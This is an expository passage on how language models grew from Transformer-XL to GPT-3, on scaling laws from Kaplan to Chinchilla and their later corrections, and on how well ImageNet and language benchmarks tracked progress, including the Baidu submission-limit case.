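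The computation needed for attention also grows faster with text length than it does for recurrence, since doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Developers therefore cut texts into segments, and a plain transformer can't use anything before the current segment. Dai, Yang and colleagues, in *Transformer-XL* (2019), stored the results from the previous segment so that the next one could attend to them. As *Efficient Transformers* (2020) explains, training doesn't pass the backward calculation through the stored results, which limits the computation needed. The method learned dependencies 80% longer than recurrent networks did and 450% longer than plain transformers did.

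On WikiText-103, Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 24.0 with 151 million parameters. A fast recurrent network of the same size had reached 33.0 a year earlier. A larger Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters, lowered the record to 18.3. That improvement cannot be attributed to architecture alone, because Epoch AI estimates that the larger model used about 640 times as much compute as the recurrent network (3.8 × 10^20 FLOP against 5.9 × 10^17).

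### Pretraining for other tasks

From 2018, language models were used mainly as a starting point for other tasks. OpenAI trained its first GPT, a transformer with 117 million parameters, to predict the next token in several thousand books. It then fine-tuned the model on labelled examples from 12 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, and the model beat the best published results on nine of them.

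Four months later, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced BERT. During pretraining, BERT predicts a selected 15% of tokens using the words on both sides. This suits tasks in which the whole text is available, but it means BERT's loss isn't comparable with the perplexity of a model that sees only earlier words. In a comparison of sizes, the version with 340 million parameters did better than the one with 110 million on all four tasks, including one with only 3,600 labelled examples. Such small datasets had previously favoured small networks. BERT's success led to what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" for ever larger models.

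In RoBERTa, Yinhan Liu and colleagues at Facebook tested how much better BERT's design could perform with better training. They kept the architecture almost unchanged and increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a task in which the model labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

| Training | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
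| BERT-Large | 86.6% |
| RoBERTa, similar text to BERT | 89.0% |
| Ten times as much text, same number of steps | 89.3% |
| Three times as many steps | 90.0% |
| Five times as many steps | 90.2% |

Two thirds of RoBERTa's gain over BERT-Large came before the researchers added any text. That first step combined much larger batches, about three times as many training sequences and small changes to the procedure, such as dropping a second pretraining task, so it reflects changes in both compute and method. The extra text added only 0.3 points until the researchers also trained for longer, which fits the image classification results. Epoch AI estimates that RoBERTa used about 30 times as much compute as BERT-Large.

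Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google made more systematic comparisons for T5, a family of transformers that treats every task as turning one text into another. They changed one feature of a starting model at a time and found that many variants of the pretraining task performed about equally well. They then compared ways to use four times as much compute. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the starting model scored 71.4. Training it for four times as long raised the score to 74.7, doubling both size and training time raised it to 77.2, and making the model four times as large raised it to 78.0. On some other tests, doubling both did slightly better than quadrupling size.

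T5's final models all trained on about one trillion tokens. Their SuperGLUE scores rose from 63.3 with 60 million parameters to 76.2 with 220 million, 82.3 with 770 million, 86.4 with 3 billion and 88.9 with 11 billion. Like BERT's and RoBERTa's results, these scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they show how well a model learns a task from labelled examples.

### GPT-2 at four sizes

GPT-2, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released in February 2019, is the first of two unusually clean tests of how model size affects performance. OpenAI trained four versions of different sizes, with the same basic design, on the same 40 gigabytes of web text, then tested them without fine-tuning, a setting known as zero-shot.

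| Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | Penn Treebank perplexity | One Billion Word perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 37.5 | 65.9 | 75.2 | 46.0% |
| 345 million | 26.4 | 47.3 | 55.7 | 55.5% |
| 762 million | 22.1 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 60.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.5 | 35.8 | 42.2 | 63.2% |
| Best earlier result | 18.3 | 46.5 | 21.8 | 59.2% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The passages were chosen so that people can guess that word only if they have read the whole passage. GPT-2's scores on LAMBADA were calculated with a filter that rules out very common words as answers.

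Every increase in size improved every result in the table. The largest model also beat the earlier records on WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank, which were set by models trained on those datasets. It was trained on far more text than the earlier models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It fell far short of the record on the One Billion Word Benchmark, probably because the benchmark's sentences are in random order, so a model that has learned from whole documents gains little from its ability to use long contexts.

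In September 2019, Mohammad Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia applied much the same design in Megatron-LM. They split each layer's multiplications among eight GPUs and used 512 GPUs in all. WikiText-103 perplexity was 19.3 with 355 million parameters, 12.8 with 2.5 billion and 10.8 with 8.3 billion. GPT-2's second version, which was about the size of the smallest Megatron-LM model, had a perplexity of 26.4. One likely reason for this 7.1-point gap is that Nvidia's training text included Wikipedia (without the test articles), while OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from its own. The gap is slightly larger than the 6.7-point improvement from GPT-2's best result to Megatron-LM's, so comparisons are more reliable within one family of models than between families.

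Microsoft's Turing-NLG followed in February 2020. It had 17 billion parameters, twice as many as Megatron-LM, and a perplexity of 10.2, only 0.6 lower.

### GPT-3 at eight sizes

GPT-3 extends the test of size much further. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), its architecture is the same as GPT-2's except for the attention patterns. In some layers, each position attends to only part of the earlier text, which saves computation. Almost all of a transformer's parameters are in its layers. With lists of length d, a standard layer has four attention matrices with d² parameters each and two further matrices with 4d² each, or 12d² in total. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288:

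12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion parameters

The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers and a width of 768. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute rose with model size while the amount of data stayed fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the largest model also trained with batches more than six times as large as the smallest model's and a learning rate ten times lower.

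GPT-3's developers tested it zero-shot and few-shot. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contains several solved examples of the task, but the model's parameters don't change. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, which the models had to answer without looking anything up.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot |
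|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 42.7% | 22.0% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 54.3% | 40.4% | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 60.4% | 63.2% | 14.0% | 26.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 63.6% | 57.0% | 19.7% | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 67.1% | 78.1% | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 70.3% | 79.1% | 38.7% | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 72.5% | 81.3% | 41.8% | 57.5% |
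| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 76.2% | 86.4% | 64.3% | 71.2% |

Zero-shot accuracy rose with every increase in model size on both tests. The effect of including examples in the prompt also depended on size. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 21 points and raised the largest model's by 10. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that average accuracy across 42 benchmarks also rose with model size, and rose faster with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot prompts.

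GPT-3's only perplexity result on the older benchmarks is 20.5 on Penn Treebank, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2. OpenAI left out WikiText-103 because GPT-3's training data contained Wikipedia. GPT-3 was also trained on more text than GPT-2, 570 gigabytes instead of 40 according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), so part of the improvement may be due to the data.

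Performance improved steadily with model size on average, but unevenly on individual tasks. Given examples, the 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of two-digit addition problems, while the largest model solved nearly all of them. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest model scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. Much smaller fine-tuned models scored far higher on that test, and T5 remained well ahead of GPT-3 on SuperGLUE as a whole.

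## Could the gains from scale be predicted?

Researchers learned to predict the loss of a large network from much smaller ones. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups found that loss falls along a power law as a network gets more data, parameters or compute. OpenAI's version of these scaling laws influenced the size of GPT-3, but DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that it allocated too much compute to parameters and too little to data. Predicting a model's loss is also not enough to predict which tasks it will be able to do.

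### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If L is the loss and x is the amount of data, parameters or compute:

L = a × x^(−k)

The exponent k sets how quickly the loss falls. If k is 0.5, four times as much data halves the loss, whether the increase is from 1,000 examples to 4,000 or from 1 million to 4 million. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

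log L = log a − k × log x

This is a straight line with slope −k, so a power law looks straight on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Researchers can make predictions by extending the line.

The line cannot stay straight forever, because even a perfect language model could not always predict the next word with certainty. The loss therefore has a lower limit above zero, called the irreducible loss. Adding this limit as a constant E gives L = E + a × x^(−k), a curve that flattens as the loss approaches E.

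### Learning curves in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested whether error follows a power law in the amount of training data. They divided each dataset into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model size for each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents and assumes that the trend continues.

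| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting words | Loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting characters | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Classifying images | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Classifying images | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |

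Most earlier theory predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so real networks improved more slowly with extra data than expected, especially in language. The rows use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable.

Better methods usually moved the line down without making it steeper. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words, and two very different speech recognisers also shared an exponent. For predicting characters, a different optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) lowered the loss by about 5% at every dataset size. With an exponent of 0.094, getting the same reduction from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data at any starting size. A method that made the line steeper would help more as scale grew. Hestness and colleagues found no such method, although LSTMs and transformers appear to have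 different exponents.

The power law held only over part of the range. With fewer than about 25 images per class, ResNets did little better than guessing, so experiments that small would have been useless for prediction. On the largest language datasets, the loss was higher than the power law predicted until the researchers adjusted the batch size and learning rate.

### Data and model size together

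Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined the effects of data and model size in one formula. For n training examples and m parameters, its main part is:

error = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

If only the model grows, the middle term shrinks towards zero but the data term stays the same, so the error levels off. The error also levels off if only the data grows, because the middle term then stays the same. Kolesnikov and colleagues' ImageNet results show the same pattern.

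The researchers fitted the formula to six image datasets and three text datasets, leaving settings such as the learning rate unchanged as the models grew. They then tested whether they could predict the results of large experiments from small ones. For ImageNet, they trained versions of ResNet-50 with at most 1.6 million parameters on at most 150,000 images, and used the results to predict the error of networks with up to 25.5 million parameters trained on up to 1.2 million images. The predictions were off by less than 5% on average, and the results were similar for Transformer-XL on WikiText-103.

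### OpenAI's laws for language

Kaplan and colleagues extended this work to much larger transformers. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the embeddings, and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Three formulas describe the loss when one resource limits it and the others are plentiful:

parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

data: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

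compute: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, and the last formula assumes the best model size for each amount of compute. None of the formulas has a floor because the researchers saw no sign of the lines flattening, though they expected that to happen eventually.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by:

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

That is a reduction of 11%. To cut the loss by a fifth, compute has to rise by a factor f for which f^(−0.05) = 0.8:

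f = 0.8^(−1/0.05) = 1.25^20 ≈ 87

Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. But a modest fall in loss can greatly reduce perplexity. If the loss falls by a fifth, from 3.0 to 2.4, perplexity falls from 20 to 11.

The study also found that the shape of a transformer matters little if its parameter count stays the same. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers, the shape used for the largest GPT-2. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions were clearly off the trend. By the formula above, however, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times as much compute, so the choice of shape could still matter to a laboratory paying for a large run.

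### Images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers to predict images, videos, pictures with captions and the answers to mathematics problems, one token at a time (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*). The loss followed a power law with a floor in nearly every case. The exponent for compute was 0.19 for photographs at 8×8 pixels, 0.16 for the same photographs at 16×16 and 0.10 at 32×32. It was 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics. The exponent therefore depends on the data and on how the data is presented to the model.

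Henighan and colleagues give an exponent of 0.048 for language, based on the GPT-3 models. That is very close to the 0.050 that OpenAI had published in a study four months before GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 model has over 100 times as many parameters as any model in that earlier study.

The advice about shape carried over less well. In the best language models, the length of the lists of numbers was about 100 times the number of layers. For images and mathematics the best ratio was only about 5 to 10, so the best networks were much deeper and narrower.

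### How to divide the compute

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as many tokens. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

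"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also pointed out that its formulas could not all hold at larger scales. Above about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for the relatively small amount of text used in training. That threshold is only about three times GPT-3's compute, though the paper cautioned that it could be ten times higher or lower. The paper speculated that the threshold might mark the point where a model has learned everything it reliably can from text.

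Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed amounts of compute. The loss was high for the smallest models, which had too few parameters, and for the largest, which saw too little text. They took the size with the lowest loss at each amount of compute, and a line fitted through the nine results showed the best size growing with compute with an exponent of 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each roughly 3.2-fold for ten times the compute.

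To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is strong evidence for the new advice, although it is a single comparison at large scale.

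Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 only 1.7. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute would have been enough for a model with about 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much this would have helped. It has the same form as Rosenfeld's:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that the published constants did not fit the data well. With corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.01 for a model with GPT-3's parameters and tokens and 1.99 for the smaller model. Although the difference is only 0.02, the better division of compute would have reached a loss of 2.01 with about 40% less compute. The wasted compute accounts for only a small part of the several-hundred-thousandfold growth in compute since AlexNet.

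### Where the error came from

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It usually falls during a run, and OpenAI had used the same long schedule for every model, so shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation in more than 900 training runs, recreating OpenAI's set-up and correcting one feature at a time.

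| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's set-up, recreated | 0.84 |
| With the last layer's compute counted | 0.71 |
| With a shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 |
| With a learning rate that falls over each run as well | 0.57 |
| With the optimiser tuned for each model size instead | 0.50 |

The original study measured an exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size. Learning rate decay made little difference, and the last set-up matched DeepMind's exponent without it.

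The largest change came from counting the last layer. OpenAI's models used the embedding table to look up tokens and again in the last layer to score all 50,257 possible next tokens, which takes far more arithmetic than looking tokens up. A model with 2 layers and a width of 128, one of the small shapes OpenAI tested, has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in this table. In GPT-3, the table is only about 0.4% of the model. Leaving the table out made small models seem much smaller than they were and made them seem to need much less compute, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

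The warm-up is the start of a run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For the smallest models, this was longer than the best training run would have been. The estimated best amount of data was therefore too high for these models and seemed to grow too slowly as models got larger.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the counting problem mostly by algebra. When they left the embedding parameters out of DeepMind's loss formula and kept to the model sizes OpenAI had tested, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

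Each of these problems fades as models grow, so the bad advice came from extending a line fitted largely to small models. The same problems affected the work on images and video. Henighan and colleagues had found exponents of about 0.7 for the best model size in every kind of data and took this as a sign of a general law. But they too left out the embeddings and, as Porian and colleagues point out, used the same long warm-up. It is still unclear whether parameters and data should grow equally for images.

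For language, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work reproduced the corrected result and found that it holds under sizable changes to the inputs of the analysis. The exact exponent may still depend on the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured 0.58 on the OpenWebText2 dataset and credited the higher value to cleaner text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's models had seen some of the text more than once.

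The floor in DeepMind's formula also changes how much compute it takes to cut the loss by a fifth, as in the earlier example. Using the corrected constants, which put the floor at 1.82, Pearce and Song calculate that the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.18. The cut then takes about 53 times the compute if the loss starts at 3.0, and about 1,600 times if it starts at 2.5. If the loss starts below 2.27, no amount of compute would be enough. A power law without a floor can therefore fit small models well but greatly overestimate the gains from larger ones.

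### Loss and skills

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, as happened when GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition jumped between its two largest versions. Porian and colleagues add that many skills do not appear in models as small as theirs, so small experiments give little basis for predicting them.

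Making a model larger can keep improving its performance on useful tasks after its loss has flattened. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The classification error kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even after the loss for predicting pixels had nearly reached its floor.

The same change in loss can also affect tasks very differently. Chinchilla's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, a reduction in loss of only about 4%. Chinchilla scored 86.8% on RACE-m, a reading test for middle-school pupils, compared with Gopher's 75.1%, but both models scored 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics.

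## How well did benchmark competitions track progress?

The ImageNet competition tracked progress in image classification fairly well. When researchers later tested the same models on new images, the ranking was almost unchanged and the gains were just as large. The scores were less reliable for small differences between leading entries, comparisons with people, and results near the top of the scale. They also measured only accuracy, so they did not show whether an improvement came from a new idea, more compute or more data.

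### The rules of the ImageNet challenge

The competition ran every year from 2010 to 2017, with a deadline for submitting predictions to the test server. The organisers released the test labels after the 2010 contest but kept later labels secret. They did not change the classification images or classes after 2012, so the 2017 winner was tested on the same 100,000 images as AlexNet.

With so many test images, chance could explain only very small differences between entries' error rates. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test images and recalculating each entry's error. In 2014, GoogLeNet's 99.9% confidence interval ran from 6.40% to 6.92% and VGG's from 7.05% to 7.60%, so GoogLeNet's lead was very unlikely to be due to chance. By 2016, the top two entries were 0.04 percentage points apart. Chance moves an error rate of 3%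 by about 0.05 points on a test of this size, so it could easily explain which of the two came first.

The competition's results also show the improvement that came with AlexNet in 2012. The winning error was 28% in 2010, 26% in 2011 and 16% in 2012 (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*). The number of entries rose from 15 in 2011 to 172 in 2016.

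In its final year, 2017, the ImageNet competition let each team enter up to five algorithms, and a change of parameters did not count as a new algorithm. The organisers then handed the contests over to Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions.

### The Baidu case

Outside the yearly contest, researchers could send predictions to the test server, but ImageNet allowed at most two submissions a week. In 2015, a team at Baidu reported a record top-5 error of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94% from earlier that year. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Image*, describe averaging six networks trained on a purpose-built supercomputer with 144 GPUs.

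Baidu's team had broken the submission limit. According to ImageNet (2015), it used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit allowed about 47 in that period. The organisers declared the results not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. They didn't use the word "disqualification" in their notice, although people often describe the outcome that way. The team apologised and added a note to its paper.

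Repeated testing can inflate a score in two ways. One is to pick the luckiest result. Suppose a team submits 200 networks that all have a true error of 5% and make unrelated mistakes. On 100,000 images, the typical random variation in each measured error is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000) ≈ 0.07 percentage points

The best of 200 such results would typically be about 2.7 times as far below the true value, at 4.81%. That gain of 0.19 points is smaller than Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. The real gain from picking the best would be smaller still, because variants of one system make many of the same mistakes. The gain also grows slowly with the number of attempts, and the best of 47 networks would already reach about 4.85%.

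The other way is to use each score to design the next submission, which can inflate scores much more. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this with an attack on a contest with yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50% and takes a majority vote among them for each item. The combined list scores well above 50% on the labels used for the leaderboard, but no better than guessing on any others. With k submissions and n labels, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), so 100 times as many submissions make it ten times as large.

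Blum and Hardt's remedy for overfitting is to publish a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Overfitting is often mild even without this rule, and they found little in a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions. They suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the rule.

Baidu's true error may have been close to 4.58%, since nobody can tell from the test scores how much the extra submissions helped. Those submissions had little effect on the overall record because ResNet reached 3.6% later that year.

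### The human error rate

The often-quoted human top-5 error of 5.1% comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had this annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, choosing up to five of the 1,000 classes for each. The annotator took about a minute per image, using a list with 13 example pictures of each class. GoogLeNet's error on the same 1,500 images was 6.8%. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%, while GoogLeNet's error on those 258 was 5.8%.

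The human error rate therefore depends heavily on the annotator's training. About 24% of the first annotator's mistakes came from not realising that the right class was on the list, and 37% came from confusing similar classes, such as breeds of dog. GoogLeNet was better at telling breeds apart but had more trouble with small objects, photo filters and drawings.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the paper behind Microsoft's 4.94% error rate, reported the first published result better than the human 5.1%. However, the human figure came from one annotator and a sample of 1,500 images, which gives it a 95% interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. The difference was far too small to show that the network did better than even this annotator. The paper also cautions that the result does not mean machines recognise objects better than people in general.

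Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a more thorough comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people and accepted several correct labels per image. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 object classes, which leave out the animals people find hard to tell apart, Shankar and colleagues found that human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet images and 11% higher on a newer set.

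### New test images

Researchers had tuned models on the same public validation images for years, so some of the progress might have come from fitting those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They used the same photo website, pictures from a similar period and nearly the same instructions for the workers who checked the labels. The table shows top-1 accuracy for four of the models they tested, including PNASNet, a network found by automated search.

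| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The widely used networks were 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new images than on the original ones, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The advantage of later models grew slightly on the new images, whereas it would have shrunk if they had mainly fitted the original ones. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all models, each point gained on the original set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new set.

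This is strong evidence that the gains up to 2018 were real. It doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, since reuse of the test images could have raised all models' scores by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new images were harder. They measured difficulty by the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its labelled object. Accuracy was about two points higher than on the original set when they chose the images with the highest agreement, and about 12 points lower when they matched the original level of agreement.

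*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in this matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured agreement was partly luck. The unfiltered web photos had lower agreement on average than ImageNet's, which had already passed a selection. A high score for a web photo was therefore more likely to be luck, and the photo's true agreement was probably lower than that of its ImageNet match. When 40 workers judged each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained, give or take 1.5, so overfitting could account for much less of the drop than before.

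### New labels for the old images

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabeled ImageNet's validation images in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They collected candidate labels from several models and asked five people whether each label applied, so an image could have more than one correct answer. Each point of accuracy gained on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones for the less accurate half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 points for the more accurate half.

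Some of the later progress came from learning how ImageNet's labels had been chosen. For example, most photos of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. The Noisy Student model matched it 71% of the time. The same procedure produced the training and validation labels, so a network could learn which of several correct labels was usually the official one.

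These findings are compatible with those of Recht and colleagues, who had copied ImageNet's labelling procedure for their new test set. A model that had learned the procedure's biases would score higher on both that test set and the original. Their study is evidence that models had not just fitted particular test images, while the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues shows that the best models had partly fitted the labelling procedure. Beyer and colleagues also included newer models, such as Noisy Student and Big Transfer.

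In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published a still larger correction, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judged about 12% of the original validation labels wrong and found objects from several classes in a third of the images. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only 0.3% of their sample of test labels wrong, but their checks were less exhaustive. With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for models trained on labelled images and by 5–6% for large language models that can process images. A likely reason is that the language models had not learned ImageNet's labelling habits as closely.

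### Scores near their ceiling

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the same proportional reduction in errors adds fewer points of accuracy as models improve. The error rate of the winning ImageNet entry trained without outside data fell from 16.4% to 11.7% between 2012 and 2013, and from 2.99% to 2.25% between 2016 and 2017. On a graph of accuracy, the earlier improvement looks six times as large (4.7 points compared with 0.74), but each improvement removed roughly a quarter of the remaining errors.

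Comparing errors instead of accuracies helps only while the labels are reliable. Suppose 1.5% of a test's labels are wrong and a model misclassifies another 1.5% of the images, for a measured error of 3%. If a better model makes half as many real mistakes, the measured error falls by only a quarter, to 2.25%. The best models have reached this range. *When does dough become a bagel?* examines models with over 97% accuracy on images with multiple correct labels and finds that nearly half of their supposed mistakes were not mistakes.

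Models reached the human baselines on language benchmarks even faster. GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, came out in April 2018 with an estimated human score of 87.1, and models passed it in June 2019. Its successor, SuperGLUE, had already come out by then, with harder tasks and a human score of 89.8. T5 came within a point of that score in 2019, and other models passed it in January 2021. The human scores came from crowd workers with little training, so passing them was no better evidence of human-level ability than getting below the 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet. Once most leading systems are above the baseline, the few remaining points also leave little room to distinguish them.

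### What the leaderboards left out

Neither the ImageNet rules nor the GLUE leaderboard limited compute or included it in the score. Deep Image's design was similar to VGG's, and Wu and colleagues credited much of its performance to their supercomputer, which let them train larger networks on bigger images. Averaging six networks also lowered the error from 5.40% for the best single network to 4.58%. ResNet's lead came much more from a new design, but both kinds of improvement counted equally in the ranking.

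Starting in 2014, the ImageNet competition had one track limited to the provided images and another that allowed outside data. Outside data did not guarantee a better result. That year, the best classification entry in the outside-data track had an error of 11.4%, compared with 6.7% for GoogLeNet in the provided-images track.

Running an old method on new data can separate the effect of more data from the effect of a better method. ImageNet also had a contest for finding every object in an image, and its training set grew between 2013 and 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the 2013 winner's method scored 22.6% when trained on the old data and 26.3% when trained on the new. The 2013 winners' improved method scored 32.0% with the new data, so the extra data added 3.7 points and the better method added 5.7. The classification contest offered no such comparison for compute.

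Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Green AI* (2019) that papers report the cost of a result alongside its accuracy. They describe the cost as proportional to a product of three numbers:

cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of experiments used to choose the settings. If a team tries 100 settings, the final run can account for as little as 1% of the compute. The paper recommends counting FLOP, which do not depend on the type of chip, and treating efficiency as a goal in its own right.

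Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues addressed the number of experiments in *Show Your Work* (2019). They recommend reporting the best score a researcher should expect after a given number of trials. For example, suppose one model always scores 80, while another scores 85 in one trial out of ten and 75 in the rest. After k trials, the expected best score of the second model is:

75 + 10 × (1 − 0.9^k)

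The second model's expected best score is 76 after one trial and 80.2 after seven. The first model is better for a researcher who can run at most six trials, and the second is better for one who can run more. A leaderboard would list only the second model's top score of 85. Melis and colleagues showed that this matters in practice when they retuned LSTMs and found that unequal tuning had put the models in the wrong order.

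### Contests for cost and time

DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford researchers started in 2017, set a target accuracy and ranked entries by what it took to reach it. For ImageNet, the target was a top-5 accuracy of 93%, about the level of a ResNet-50. The lowest cost of reaching it on rented cloud computers fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in about a year, a factor of 184.

That doesn't mean algorithms became 184 times as efficient. The cost of a run is:

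cost = training compute ÷ operations per second × price per second

Better algorithms reduce the first term. Entrants from the research group fast.ai, for example, began training on small images and switched to larger ones later. Faster chips, low-precision arithmetic and better software all raise the number of operations per second, and cloud companies can change the price. If each of the three terms had improved by a factor of 5.7, the cost would have fallen by the full factor of 184. The first entries were not the cheapest runs possible at the time, so part of the fall came from people trying to save money for the first time. Like the usual compute figures, the cost leaves out failed runs and tuning.

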